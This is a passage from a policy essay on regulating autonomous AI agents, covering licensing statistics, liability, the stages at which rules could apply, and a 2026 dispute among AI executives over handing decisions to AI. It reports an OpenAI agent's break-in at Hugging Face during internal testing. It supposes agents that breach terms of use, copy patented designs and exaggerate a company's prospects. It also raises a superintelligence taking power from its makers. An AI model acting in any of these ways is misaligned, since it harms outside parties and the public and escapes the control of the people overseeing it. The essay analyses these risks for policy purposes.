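Licensing a general agent would be much harder. By a statistical rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in *N* attempts takes about 3*N* attempts without a failure. To show that an agent makes a disastrous mistake less than once in a million tasks, testers would need about three million tasks without one. The tasks would also have to resemble the agent's future work, and testers might have to start again after a major update to the model. Driving systems come close to meeting these conditions, but an agent meant to do anything a person can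 do on a computer does not.

### Suing after the harm

Five days after the freeway ban, California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

The allegation concerns OpenAI's own actions, so it doesn't raise the question of who is responsible for an agent's choices. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) imagines a founder who tells several agents to research a market, build a prototype and prepare an investor pitch, then leaves them alone. One may break a website's terms of use, another may copy a patented design, and a third may exaggerate the company's prospects. The agents aren't legal persons, so nobody can sue them, and it may be hard to hold the founder liable for acts she didn't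 order or know about. Lawmakers have started to anticipate such cases. Kolt notes that recent laws in California and New York refer to the risk of an advanced model doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) argues for treating AI as a tool that people use for their own purposes, because granting machines agency takes it away from people. This view is doubtful as a description of what current systems can do, but it is a good legal default because it leaves a person or company answerable for the result.

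A claim based on inadequate safeguards is likely to lead to a long argument about what would have been adequate. Under the strict liability Aguirre proposes, California would not have to prove that the safeguards were inadequate. Under either approach, the court acts only after the harm has occurred, which is tolerable for a break-in but not for a catastrophe.

### Training, release or use

The same model can answer questions in one product and take actions in another, so each of these rules has to define what it covers. A government can regulate how developers train the model, what they release, or what customers do with it.

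| Stage | Example of a rule | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Aguirre's cap on computation | Software that turns a permitted model into an agent |
| Release | Feng and colleagues' certificate | Agents that a company runs internally |
| Use | The EU's human overseer for high-risk systems | Users nobody is watching, and goals that training has already produced |

Regulators would have the fewest companies to monitor under a rule about training, but the rule would apply too early to distinguish a chatbot from an agent. A rule strict enough to prevent dangerous agents would probably also prevent useful oracles that run on the same model.

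Rules about release apply to finished products, but the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test inside OpenAI, before any customer was involved. Products can also change after release. Microsoft now lets outside developers adjust some of its models directly, so a certificate would have to lapse with every adjustment, and someone would have to detect each one.

Rules about use can be the most precise because use is where the harm occurs. California can ban driverless cars from a freeway without considering what else their software could do. But such rules are harder to enforce for a coding agent, which may have millions of users, each able to switch off the approval prompts in private. A government that wants to enforce limits on autonomy would need some rules at all three stages, with the strictest on the few companies able to train the most capable models.

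### Lost benefits, human error and rivals

Waymo's figures are also the best argument against limits on autonomy. If they are right, a law requiring a human driver in every taxi would cause many more injuries than it prevented. Adding a person to a good system can make it worse, as in advanced chess.

The missile alarm of 1980 supports keeping humans in control, which is compatible with letting cars drive themselves. Car crashes are frequent enough to count, and each is small compared with the benefits of the whole fleet, so a government can allow the cars on the road and monitor their crash record. Nobody can collect such a record for nuclear wars. It therefore makes sense to allow autonomy where mistakes are countable and limited, and to require human control where a single mistake could be irreversible.

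Aguirre responds to the complaint about lost benefits by saying that tools could deliver almost everything people want from AI, including medical and scientific advances. He adds that good regulation changes the direction of innovation, not its amount. That seems too optimistic, because human review alone would slow some work, and people die when a treatment is found later. Whether the restriction is worth these delays depends on how likely one thinks a disaster is.

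The hardest objection is that a country that limits its own developers may only hand the lead to a rival that doesn't. Aguirre proposes that the United States and China each decide, in their own interest, not to build superintelligence, and then verify the agreement through the chip supply. He mentions that armies have chosen not to create cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, though they probably could. But he concedes that attempts to stop a major power from building something it badly wants have a poor record.

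His stronger reply is that if a superintelligent system would take power instead of giving it to its makers, the first country to build one would lose along with everyone else, so a rival's recklessness is no reason to copy it. Governments that believed this would find an agreement much easier to keep. Those that expect to control what they build will still see a decisive advantage in building it first, and chip inspections will not change that expectation.

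### Who should make the decisions

In November 2026, the leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI.

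Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. At Microsoft, chief executive Satya Nadella had already said that superintelligence must remain "under human control" (Compton, 2026, *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*), and Suleyman had written that "humans matter more than AI".

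Anthropic answered that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

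Amodei's distinction is reasonable at the extremes, and it roughly matches the difference between a licensed taxi and the systems that Aguirre wants to prohibit. Most difficult cases fall in between. Ranking emergency patients, choosing whom to hire and setting a city's budget are all tasks, but an AI that did enough of them would be governing in practice, even if no parliament had voted to let it. The executives do not say in their statements how many such tasks are too many, and all of their companies sell agents.

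Even Aguirre doesn't permanently rule out a handover to machines. He accepts that people may one day decide machines would run the world better, provided they decide together, with a deep scientific understanding of AI and without a race between companies. He and the Anthropic employees in Axios' report could therefore agree that a handover might someday be right, yet disagree completely about whether anyone is in a position to choose it now.
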